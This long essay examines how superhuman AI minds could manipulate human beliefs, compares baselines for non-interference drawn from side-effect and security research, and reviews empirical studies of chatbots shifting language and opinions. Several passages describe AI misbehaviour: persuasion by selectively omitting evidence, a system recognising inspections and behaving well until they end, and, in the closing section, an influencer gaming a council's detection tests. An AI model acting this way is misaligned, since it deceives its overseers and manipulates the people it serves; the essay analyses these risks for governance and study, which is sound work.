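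Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that it is hard to persuade someone respectfully when a belief matters to them for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends. A persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive, and one who raises them openly is uncivil, because doing so suggests that the person does not believe on the evidence. One who quietly works around them is manipulative. Marshall thinks this creates only a presumption against political persuasion, which other considerations can outweigh and fully informed consent may remove. A mind that foresees every reaction would lack the excuse human persuaders often have, that they don't know why someone holds a belief.

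Tsai and Galley disagree less than they seem to. Both think a speaker insults someone by distrusting her judgement, whether the speaker shows that distrust by arguing or by keeping quiet. A superhuman mind could address much of both complaints by letting the listener decide, arguing when she asks it to and stopping when she tells it to.

### Misleading with selected truths

An invited argument can still mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. The speaker has tossed the coin 20 times and seen 10 heads and 10 tails, but reports eight of the heads without mentioning the other 12 tosses.

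A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one. If the listener takes the eight heads to be the whole record, she multiplies her even odds by 1.5 eight times, which gives about 25.6 to 1, or a 96% probability that the coin is weighted. A tail is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one. The full record therefore gives odds of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.056 to 1, a probability of about 5%.

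The listener was misled because she assumed she had heard everything. Her arithmetic was correct, and the speaker did not lie. Suppose she had known that there were 20 tosses, and had learned from the speaker only that at least eight were heads. A fair coin produces at least that many about 87% of the time and the weighted coin almost always does, so she would have put the chance of a weighted coin at about 54%. Just having to disclose how much evidence it held would have removed most of the speaker's advantage. To bring her estimate down to 5%, the speaker would have had to show her the full record.

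Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a harder case, in which the speaker sincerely and reasonably believes the conclusion it argues for. Suppose a superhuman mind knows that a coin is weighted toward heads, from a calculation no human could follow. The coin landed heads only ten times in 20 tosses, a fluke that such a coin produces about one time in a hundred. The mind leaves out the tails because they would mislead the listener, and she ends up believing the truth. Breakey says this still wrongs her if she had no compelling reason to expect the omission. It fails what he calls a sunlight test, because it works only if she does not know about it. Her belief is also fragile, because if she later saw the tails, she would probably drop it and stop trusting the speaker. He adds that even an infallible persuader can fail to respect a listener in this way, so being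 right would not excuse a superhuman mind.

### What would balanced disclosure require?

A duty of balanced disclosure would go further than a ban on lying, by requiring a persuader to mention the facts that it expects the listener to count against its case. Breakey accepts several limits on this duty. People need not search their memories for contrary evidence, and someone short of time may put the most telling points first. A salesperson or a politician may argue one side, because everyone expects it, and judges may keep some evidence from jurors who know that evidence can be excluded.

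Most of these excuses would be weaker for a superhuman mind, which could search its memory with little effort. But the farmer would have limited time to read what it found. The coin's record fits on one line, while everything she might consider relevant to selling her land could fill several books. People in the British experiments already had trouble telling when a chatbot was wrong, even in a short conversation. The mind would have to choose what to show her, which would give it back much of the power the duty was meant to remove.

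Somebody would also have to judge whether the selection was balanced. The mind has an interest in the answer, and the farmer cannot assess what she has not seen. An official could judge it only if he had access to what the mind knows and there were some agreed view of what is relevant, which is often disputed. In Breakey's example, a supporter of abortion rights leaves out facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead her listener, who would consider them important. A court avoids the need for a balanced speaker by hearing a speaker from each side. The farmer could do the same if she had a second mind of equal ability, with the same evidence and a reason to argue against the sale.

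### Which account could serve as a rule?

Defining manipulation as hidden influence comes closest to giving the law a usable rule. A law could require a superhuman mind to say who it is, whom it speaks for and what it wants, and to admit when it is holding back evidence that the listener would probably count against it. Investigators could check much of this against the mind's records. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. A disclosure law would miss nagging, which might need a separate rule about accepting a refusal. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason could add a ban on subliminal techniques, but not much more.

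Noggle's account would make a poor rule, because officials would need to decide which desires and emotions are the right ones. A government with that power could do more damage than the manipulators. The account is still useful as an ideal for an honest speaker.

Gorin's and Klenk's account is the better ideal, and inspectors could partly test for it. The inspectors could give copies of the farmer's persuader a version of her case in which selling would ruin her, and see whether the copies still recommended selling. This would catch a careless system, but a more capable one might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The inspectors would also need to decide what counts as ruin for someone who cares more about her father's land than about money.

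## What would count as not interfering when the stronger minds are always present?

Protecting the islanders who overhear the digital composers would take a broader rule than a ban on manipulation. A rule of non-interference would require the stronger minds to leave human beliefs and customs alone, or would at least limit how far they may alter the course of human life. Applying this rule requires knowing the baseline, meaning the course human life would otherwise have taken, and there are several candidates for it.

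Keeping quiet is not enough for a mind to comply if it can foresee the effects of its silence. Suppose the composers can foresee that the old tunes will die out if they play on as before, that warning the islanders would save about half the tunes, and that playing only at night would save nearly all. Whatever the composers do, including nothing, they knowingly choose one of these futures. They can't plead ignorance, as a human neighbour could if he had never thought about the effect of his music.

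### One belief, three measurements

The figures in this toy example are invented. When digital minds settle near the island, 20% of the islanders believe that children no longer need to learn the old tunes. Over the next thirty years, trade and emigration alone would raise that share to 35%. It would reach 50% if the digital minds were visible but silent, and 60% if they also said what they thought.

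| Baseline | Share holding the belief | Interference if they speak | Interference if they stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state before contact | 20% | 40 points | 30 points |
| The course without the neighbours | 35% | 25 points | 15 points |
| The course if they stay passive from now on | 50% | 10 points | 0 points |

The same speech therefore counts as 40, 25 or 10 points of interference, depending on the baseline. A law that allowed 20 points would let the neighbours speak under the third baseline but not under the other two. If the law allowed only 12 points and used the second baseline, the neighbours would break it even by staying silent, and would have to hide or move away.

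### Keeping the world as it was

AI researchers ran into the same choice while trying to build systems that do a task without wrecking things along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied programs that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. At each step they gave the program

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

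where d measures how far the world has departed from the baseline and β sets how heavily that departure weighs against the task.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the program started. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The program's only task was to cross the room, which it could do just as quickly without touching the food. Under two of the three measures of departure from the baseline that they tried, the program took the dish off the belt. If the customer had eaten the sushi, the original state could not have been restored, so the program received a smaller penalty for stopping him.

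On the island, a mind with this baseline would have a reason to prevent the 15 points of change that the islanders would have made themselves. For instance, it might hold back letters from relatives who had emigrated. The baseline protects a culture as it is at one moment, including whatever its members were about to give up.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, gives the world before superintelligence a more generous role. It suggests that a superintelligence could aim at non-coercion and use the earlier world to determine which things continue to exist and grow with some autonomy. Things would qualify because they already existed, even if something better could replace them. The islanders could then change as much as they liked. The essay compares their situation to living under the laws of physics, which govern every detail of human life without coercing anyone.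 The comparison is weak in the respect that matters here, because nobody chose the laws of physics after working out what each possible set would lead people to believe.

### The course without the neighbours

The second baseline is how human life would have gone on changing if the stronger minds had never arrived. This is probably the most natural meaning of being left alone for the islanders. But it creates a different bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their simulations, a program earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. If the program had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase kept counting as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

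A digital mind could face the same incentive after doing something good. If it talked the islanders out of a false rumour that their well was poisoned, their beliefs would differ from the baseline for as long as the rumour would have lasted. A penalty for that difference, applied year after year, would give the mind a reason to restart the rumour.

The baseline also gets harder to reconstruct over time. Digital minds and humans who share a society will affect each other through work, trade, schooling and friendship, and small early differences can grow into large ones. After fifty years, nobody under fifty will remember life without digital minds. Suppose an estimate of how the islanders would have developed without visitors starts out uncertain by one point, and the uncertainty doubles every decade. After fifty years it would be 32 points, more than the 25 points of interference the estimate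 was supposed to measure. A human group kept away from the neighbours could serve as a comparison, if one existed. Better forecasts would still not settle whether a given difference was a corruption or an improvement, because that depends on the judge's moral view.

The closest thing to a working estimate of this baseline comes from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on a video site or a news feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how a person's tastes would have developed "naturally". Ideally, they thought, these would be the tastes of someone who could see and absorb everything on offer. No such person exists, so they used the tastes people would form if they received random recommendations. They then calculated how much users with those tastes would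 have valued the things they chose under the real recommender. A large gap between that value and the value users actually placed on their choices suggests that the recommender has made people easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users. A recommender trained only to keep users engaged over the long run scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users had at the time, but −1.09 when judged by their "natural" tastes, meaning those they would have developed under random recommendations. A second recommender, trained to also satisfy users' original and natural tastes, scored 5.28 and 4.57 on the same two measures. Protecting the users therefore reduced engagement by about 30%. The simulated users followed rules of taste that the researchers had written, so the figures are weak evidence about real people. Random recommendations also shifted users' tastes in the simulation,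 in roughly the opposite direction from the trained recommender, so they don't show what those tastes would have been without any recommender.

### Passive from now on, or passive at each step

A legislature that meets after the digital minds have arrived may prefer to take their presence as given and ask what would happen if they stayed passive from now on, which is the third baseline. This is easier to estimate, because people will have seen the minds keep quiet on some subjects. But under this baseline, the effects of their mere presence don't count as interference. In the toy case, those effects are 15 points, more than their speech adds.

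"Passive" also has more than one meaning. The composers could be passive while playing at noon or while playing at midnight, with very different results for the old tunes. If they can choose which of these counts as doing nothing, they set their own baseline. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) guards against this by requiring that the baseline not depend, even indirectly, on the action being judged.

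The fourth baseline compares the world after each action with the world as it would have been if the mind had done nothing at that one step. Krakovna and colleagues found that this removed the bad incentives in both the sushi restaurant and the vase simulation. The program receives a single penalty when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by breaking it later.

For influence on beliefs, the difficulty is that each action is compared with a baseline that already includes the effects of all earlier actions. Suppose the neighbours' ten-point effect comes from ten remarks, each adding one point. A law that allowed up to two points per remark would never stop them, even if they went on to make forty such remarks. The law could add the points up instead, but then if a neighbour said something misleading and later corrected it, both remarks would count against the neighbour, even though the islanders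 ended up with the beliefs they would have had anyway.

Many effects are also delayed. A remark to a schoolgirl may change what she teaches her own children thirty years later. Krakovna and colleagues account for delays by running both worlds forward, with the program doing nothing in each, and comparing them at each step. They could do this because they gave the program a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

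Inaction can be a poor standard even with a perfect model. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driving program does nothing at any given moment, the car crashes and the passenger's coffee spills. The program therefore receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Similarly, suppose a digital mind ran the island's only newspaper. If it stopped, rumours would replace the news, so slanted reporting would not count as interference as long as it misled people no more than the rumours would have. The more people come to depend on the stronger minds, the more harm this baseline permits.

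### How far people have moved, or what they can still reach

All the figures in the toy case measure distance. Krakovna and colleagues prefer relative reachability, which instead measures what has become harder or impossible to reach. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily one could get there from the baseline with how easily one can get there now. It counts only the losses and averages them over all the states.

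Suppose the islanders could adopt any of five policies on teaching the old tunes, and all five would remain open in the baseline. If the last person who can play the tunes dies without a pupil, and this rules out two of the policies, the simplest version of the measure gives 2/5, or 0.4. If opinion moves from 20% to 60% but someone keeps teaching, the measure gives zero. It comes close to measuring lock-in, and islanders who welcome change but want to keep their options open might care about it more than about the percentages. But it ignores how people live. An island where nobody ever plays the old tunes gets a perfect score of zero as long as somebody could play them. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that the exact measure is impractical to calculate for anything more complicated than their small grid worlds.

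### Removing the motive

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove a system's incentive to steer delicate parts of the world, rather than limit its effect on them. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method trains a system to value its actions as though the delicate part would follow a baseline course whatever the system did, so the system has nothing to gain by steering it.

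In the simplest example, a program earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A program trained by the new method plans as if the person will still be standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it will take the short path. A digital bookseller trained this way could respond to a change in its customers' tastes but would have no reason to cause one.

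In a second simulation, recommenders learned to show ten types of user the articles they would click on, and users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their approach is safe only where the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they offer no proof. Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. In this simulation, the researchers protected users' tastes but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty to the service.

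The method would suit the widower's case, where the problem is that the assistant profits from his loneliness, but it wouldn't help the islanders, because the composers have no motive to change them.

### What people are owed

Two officials could agree on every percentage in the toy case and still disagree about whether the neighbours' speech had interfered by 10 points or by 25. More measurement would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what the islanders were entitled to. The fifth baseline makes that question explicit by comparing what happens with what ought to happen.

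The idea has a precedent in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick wanted to distinguish threats from offers, which both take the form "if you do this, I will do that". He proposed that a threat makes the listener worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes the listener better off. But "expected" can mean usual or morally required. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a man every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the man does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

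Under a moral baseline, the islanders' neighbours can do wrong by staying silent as well as by speaking. Suppose the neighbours owe the islanders honest answers to their questions, and those answers alone would bring the belief to 55%. If the neighbours also campaigned, they would interfere by 5 points, and if they refused to answer, they would miss the baseline by 5 points in the other direction.

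However, the rule can no longer settle any argument about what people are owed, because applying it requires already knowing what they are owed. Nozick suggested that when the usual course differs from the morally required one, the baseline should be whichever the affected person prefers. That would let the islanders choose, which seems right. But 20% of them held the belief before contact and 60% may hold it afterwards, so they might choose differently before and after. If they choose after contact, the neighbours will have influenced the standard used to judge their influence. It would be safer for a community to choose its baseline early and record its reasons, although an early choice may bind grandchildren who would have chosen something else.

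### The definition from computer security

Computer scientists have a definition of non-interference that doesn't require measuring how much one party influences another. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it to describe computers that keep secrets. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it means that nothing one party does can influence what the other later sees.

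Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, sets it out for a machine with two groups of users, High and Low. High users handle secrets, and Low users must learn nothing about what High users do. The machine S is non-interfering if, for every possible history of inputs *tr* and every next input *c*,

Output_L(S, *tr*, *c*) = Output_L(S, purge_H(*tr*), *c*).

Here the humans are the Low users and the digital minds are the High users. Output_L is what Low users see, and purge_H deletes every High input from the history. Humans must therefore see exactly the same thing whether or not the digital minds did anything.

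By this standard, any contact is interference. If a digital mind says good morning to a fisherman, he hears something he would not have heard if the mind's inputs had been deleted. Refusing to speak can also break the rule. In Ryan's example, a Low user asks to create a file and is told that a file of that name already exists. If the existing file is secret, the refusal reveals that it exists. Similarly, if a mind answers the fisherman's questions about the weather and the harvest but goes quiet when he asks about the dam, he learns something about the dam.

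The definition still depends on the choice of baseline. If the sight of the neighbours' lights on the horizon counts as one of their inputs, deleting those inputs gives the course events would take without neighbours, and if it doesn't, the result is the course with silent neighbours. The rule also limits only how High affects Low. High can still see everything Low does, so a mind could study every islander closely without breaking the rule.

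Non-interference is also hard to prove. Ryan points out that no single history can show that a system is non-interfering, because the definition compares different histories. Even with a complete recording of everything the neighbours ever said to the islanders, we would still need to know what the islanders would have seen and heard if the neighbours had acted differently, and we can't rerun a society to find out. Engineers can often prove the property for a computer from its design, but nobody has the design of a society. The 1982 version also covers only machines in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and researchers have since proposed several competing extensions to systems that involve chance.

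The strict rule is usually impractical even for computers. A login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, which reveals a little about the secret. Practical systems therefore allow controlled release of information. In the military systems that inspired this research, a security officer may lower a file's classification once its contents are no longer sensitive, and the computer models give certain trusted users a similar power. Where engineers cannot close a leak, they may limit how much information it can carry per second, for example by adding random delays, though this also slows the machine down. A human society could similarly let approved messages through a single gate, or limit how much information the stronger minds may send.

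### What twenty answers can carry

Limiting how much a superhuman mind can tell people can protect them much less than it seems to. Suppose the islanders let the mind answer only 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers. If the mind can foresee what the islanders will do after each sequence, it can choose among about a million futures for the island.

A million is an upper limit, because many sequences would lead to much the same outcome and the islanders might ignore the answers. For a rough estimate of how much the choice could matter, suppose that the share of islanders who give up the old tunes varies across courses like random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of a million such draws is on average almost five standard deviations above the mean, so a mind with perfect foresight could add nearly 10 points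 to the share, as much as free speech added in the toy case. With only ten questions, it would have about a thousand courses to choose from but could still add 6.5 points, about two-thirds as much.

A duty to tell the truth helps much more. If every question has a definite true answer, an honest mind has only one reply to each, and the power shifts to whoever writes the questions. But if the mind may decline to answer, it can choose between truth and silence on each question, which again gives it about a million possible courses. A rule that limits what superhuman minds say would therefore also have to control when they may stay silent.

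### Özkural's clause for an AI

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) suggested an early rule of this kind for AI systems, a "non-interference clause" that generalises Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It could forbid an AI to have any physical contact with other intelligent beings, damage them physically, or do anything that would shorten their lives. Özkural thought fears of an AI destroying humanity were far-fetched, but he offered the clause as one way designers might constrain a powerful autonomous system.

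Özkural went further with a "prime directive", named after Star Trek's rule against disturbing a society's natural development. The directive would stop an AI from interfering with the activities of any other intelligent being. He thought designers could state it mathematically, so that the AI would try to make what happens around another being statistically independent of the AI's actions. This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's condition, with probabilities in place of exact outputs.

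Özkural saw that an AI with no other constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", so he wanted to add social instincts, such as attachment to a particular person whom the AI would imitate, pride and shame, and perhaps a wish to belong to human society. These additions conflict with the directive, because an AI that seeks people's company and acceptance will affect what they think and so cannot keep their lives independent of its actions. His clause against physical damage is easier to reconcile with keeping company, but it would allow a superhuman mind to talk the farmer out of her land.

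## How could anyone tell that a population's beliefs had been manipulated?

Suppose a digital mind that builds bridges has spent two years talking with the people of a river town. Many more of them now believe their old bridge is unsafe, and the council suspects manipulation. Nobody on the council heard the conversations, so it has to work backwards from the belief. It could use an outcome test, which examines what people now believe, or a process test, which examines how they came to believe it.

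### Judging the beliefs themselves

The simplest outcome test is whether people's beliefs are accurate. The council can send engineers to inspect the bridge, and if it is sound when the council believed otherwise, something has gone wrong. But honest advisers make mistakes too, and a manipulator can lead people to a true belief, as in Breakey's case of the weighted coin. If the builder understands steel better than any human engineer, the council may have nobody who can check its claims. And some of what the builder changed, such as how much people care about the bridge's looks, is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

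The council could also ask whether the new belief serves the builder. One such belief proves little, since a dentist also profits when a patient correctly believes that a tooth needs filling. The council would learn more from a pattern across many beliefs. Suppose the town has changed its mind on 20 separate questions in which the builder has a stake, and 18 of the changes favour the builder. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the builder, 18 or more would favour it only about once in 5,000 times. But a builder of good bridges would profit from many accurate beliefs, so before suspecting manipulation, the council would need to know how often honest advice would have favoured the builder.

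Finally, the council could ask the townspeople to reflect on their new belief and see whether they still endorse it. The philosopher Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* gives a strong reason to distrust this kind of test. In his example, Beth is a gifted philosopher with a life outside her work, and her dean wishes she were more like Ann, who values work above nearly everything. The dean has brainwashers secretly copy Ann's values into Beth overnight. When Beth reflects on her new values the next day, she endorses them wholeheartedly because she is judging them by those same values. A test based only on the two women's present outlook must give the same result for both, but Mele thinks Ann holds her values autonomously and Beth does not.

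### Judging how people got there

Gerald Dworkin responds to cases like Beth's by requiring critical reflection to have "procedural independence", meaning freedom from manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that the theory then has to define these conditions. The council could not use the theory to detect manipulation without already knowing what manipulation is.

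John Christman lets the affected person decide. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (online edition 2020) quotes his main condition: a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited their reflection. In later work, which Quante assesses in *Autonomous by default* (2012), Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. He writes mainly about desires, but the council could adapt his test by showing the townspeople exactly how the builder had chosen its arguments and asking whether they still accepted the result. Beth would probably fail this test once she heard about the brainwashers, unless they had also made her approve of brainwashing.

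A different process test, based on Gorin's and Klenk's accounts of manipulation, is whether the townspeople would have been persuaded just as easily if the bridge had been sound. This test doesn't depend on their approval.

Work on adaptive preferences gives another reason to look at history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People similarly stop wanting what they cannot have, often without noticing. Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want less. Both kinds of people may end up equally content, so an outcome test would not tell them apart. But preferences can adapt without a manipulator. If young people in the town stop wanting to be engineers because the digital builder is always better, their preferences may fail a process test even though nobody tried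 to influence them. Those preferences might still meet Christman's own standard. In his *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), he discusses conditions that effectively prevent reflection altogether, and doubts that they typically apply to victims of oppression.

Process tests also risk classifying nearly everything people believe as manipulated. Most people absorbed their religion, manners and politics as children, when they were too young to resist, and few adults could give an accurate history of their opinions. Christman concedes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that an account built on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Even the feeling of having chosen freely is poor evidence of having done so. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems could play a growing part in causing people's actions while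 people still felt in control.

### A shielded town and an exposed one

The council could compare towns instead of relying on anyone's memory. In this invented example, 30% of people in each of two towns initially think their old bridge is unsafe. The share rises to 48% in the exposed town, where the builder talks to people, and to 36% in the shielded town, where it has no contact with anyone.

| | Before | After | Rise |
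|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed town | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Shielded town | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Difference | | | 12 points |

If the two towns would otherwise have changed alike, the shielded town shows what would have happened without contact, and contact accounts for the 12-point difference. That assumption is risky with only two towns, because a local event, such as a lorry breaking through a bridge deck, might have changed beliefs in one of them. If local events typically move a town by 5 points either way, two towns will often differ by 7 points by chance, and a difference of 12 would not be very surprising. With twenty towns in each group, assigned at random, the typical chance difference between the two averages would fall to about 1.6 points, and a difference of 12 would be hard to attribute to chance.

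Studying more towns would not show whether people had learned something or been manipulated. The builder could have produced the same 12 points by showing people photographs of real cracks in the girders or by frightening them with films of collapses in other countries.

Talk between the towns also spoils the comparison. Suppose nobody in the shielded town would have changed their mind unprompted, and its whole 6-point rise came from cousins and lorry drivers repeating what the builder had said. The true effect of contact in the exposed town would then be 18 points. So even if the council is sure that opinion would not have fallen on its own, the same survey figures fit any effect from 12 points to 18, depending on how much people talked. A council could choose towns further apart, but distant towns probably differ in other ways.

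### Planting false claims

To find out whether people were learning, researchers could have the builder argue for a mix of true claims and planted false ones. Suppose 12 in every 100 listeners come to accept a true claim and 10 in every 100 come to accept a false one. Being convinced by the builder would then be almost no evidence that a claim was true. A listener who started at even odds should be only about 55% confident (12/22) after being convinced. If only 2 in 100 accepted the false claims, that figure would be about 86% (12/14).

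This would test the question about sound bridges, but the results would partly reflect how well the listeners spot falsehoods. People may be just as bad at spotting them from a human neighbour, so the researchers would need human persuaders for comparison. The test would also show only what happens when the builder argues for something false, which an honest builder would refuse to do unless the researchers ordered it to or gave it doctored inspection reports.

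Planting false claims raises an ethical problem. In a town of 10,000, a planted claim that raised belief by 10 percentage points would mislead 1,000 people, and some of them might drive an hour out of their way to avoid a safe bridge. Asking residents for detailed consent would reveal which claims to doubt. Telling them only that some claims would be false would make them warier than usual, so the results might not apply to ordinary life.

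Existing experiments with planted errors avoid much of this by using invented material. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified medical images with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, then made the same kind of error without it. The researchers invented the clinical setting, the images and the AI itself, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody left with false beliefs about a real illness. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a similarly harmless task, in which people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad. People changed their first answers 32.7% of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. These studies show that people will follow a mistaken AI, but a council would need to know what people come to believe about their own bridge.

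### Chatbot words in human speech

Researchers have already measured a drift in word use across a large population without planting anything. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did. An early study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that words typical of language models were becoming more common in machine-learning papers and conference talks. But academics often write out their talks beforehand, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so the talks may not show a change in how they speak.

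In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the same words in unscripted conversation. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, up to April 2026. They had no population shielded from ChatGPT to compare against, so they built a substitute called a synthetic control. For each word ChatGPT favoured, they combined words it did not favour into a mixture whose use had risen and fallen in step with that word before November 2022. They then used the mixture to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

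In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, though chance could more easily explain that result, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The timing also fits, because the researchers found no comparable change when they repeated the analysis with various earlier dates in place of the real release date.

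In another experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The podcast study has a problem similar to talk between towns, because ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the comparison words. Yakura and his co-authors cannot fully rule this out. They also argue that a few heavily used systems can affect people who have never used them, through people who have. Luckily for the researchers, one model with a peculiar vocabulary dominated the market for about 18 months, which gave them something to trace. An influencer whose opinions resembled those of many humans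 would not leave such a trace.

It would be a stretch to call any of this manipulation, since most people would not mind learning that a chatbot had taught them to say "mug". The later decline of "delve" offers some hope that populations can correct themselves. After the press and social media identified it as a chatbot's word, its use in science podcasts fell to 15% below the estimate. But OpenAI's newer models also used "delve" less, so public embarrassment may not fully explain the decline, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed popular.

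### Opinions from writing assistants

People's opinions can shift in a similar way while they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that offered to finish their sentences and had secret instructions to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those with the critical assistant. About half of the people whose own view the assistant contradicted still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

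Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for people's opinions beforehand. Members of the same group later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Even the people who accepted none of its words, about 30%, shifted towards its view. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so the information alone does not explain the result. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task and again found a shift towards the assistant's view.

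Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI help described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. This weakens any process test that relies on asking people. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference, although in another study a warning did offer some protection against openly persuasive chatbots. Telling people afterwards did not help either, so researchers who planted false claims in a town could not count on undoing the harm by admitting what they had done. Nobody has yet tested whether these shifts in people's views last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

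*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why people notice so little. Suggestions that appeared while writers were forming their ideas influenced what felt natural to say next, and the writers then reworked the machine's framing in their own tone and from their own experience. By the end, they may have found it hard to tell which thoughts they had started with. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

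People also approve machine-written opinions rather easily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political proposals, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. Some paragraphs were no doubt accurate, but a council that treated a signature as proof of endorsement would be relying on the signer's quick review of the text.

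### Narrower opinions and styles

Comparing averages can miss a change in the spread of opinion. If half a town rates a proposal at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, the average is 50. If everyone later settles on 50, the average is unchanged, even though the town's disagreement has disappeared.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found some movement of this kind in writing. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so.

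Their second analysis avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the original drafts and comments to three language models. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all tended in the same direction. Asked only to correct grammar, one model reversed a student's claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Old documents like these make a good baseline because later influences can't have changed them. But the analysis measures how models edit a text when the students have no chance to reject the edits.

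Evidence of narrowing over time is more mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform without changing its core content. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that most such research compares purely machine-written text with purely human text, which reveals little about people who write with some AI help.

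*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) shows how easily an older trend could mislead a council. Its researchers trained software to guess academics' native languages from their English. The software scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower on papers written after language models arrived than on papers written before modern machine translation. Most of that drop came before language models, and the later part was small enough to be chance. Rewriting the papers with a language model did blur the signs of native language further, so the models can have this effect, but someone comparing only the two periods would have attributed too much of the drop to them.

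### An influencer that knows the tests

Unlike GPT-3, a superhuman mind might try to escape detection by working out how the council was testing it and changing its behaviour. If the council required accuracy, the builder could still manipulate people by choosing which true things to say. If the council counted how often opinions shifted in the builder's favour, the builder could balance the count by losing ten minor arguments about lamp posts and winning ten important ones about bridges. If the council asked people whether they approved of how they had been persuaded, the builder could choose, from thousands of routes to the same belief, one they would approve of, such as asking them questions until they reached the conclusion themselves.

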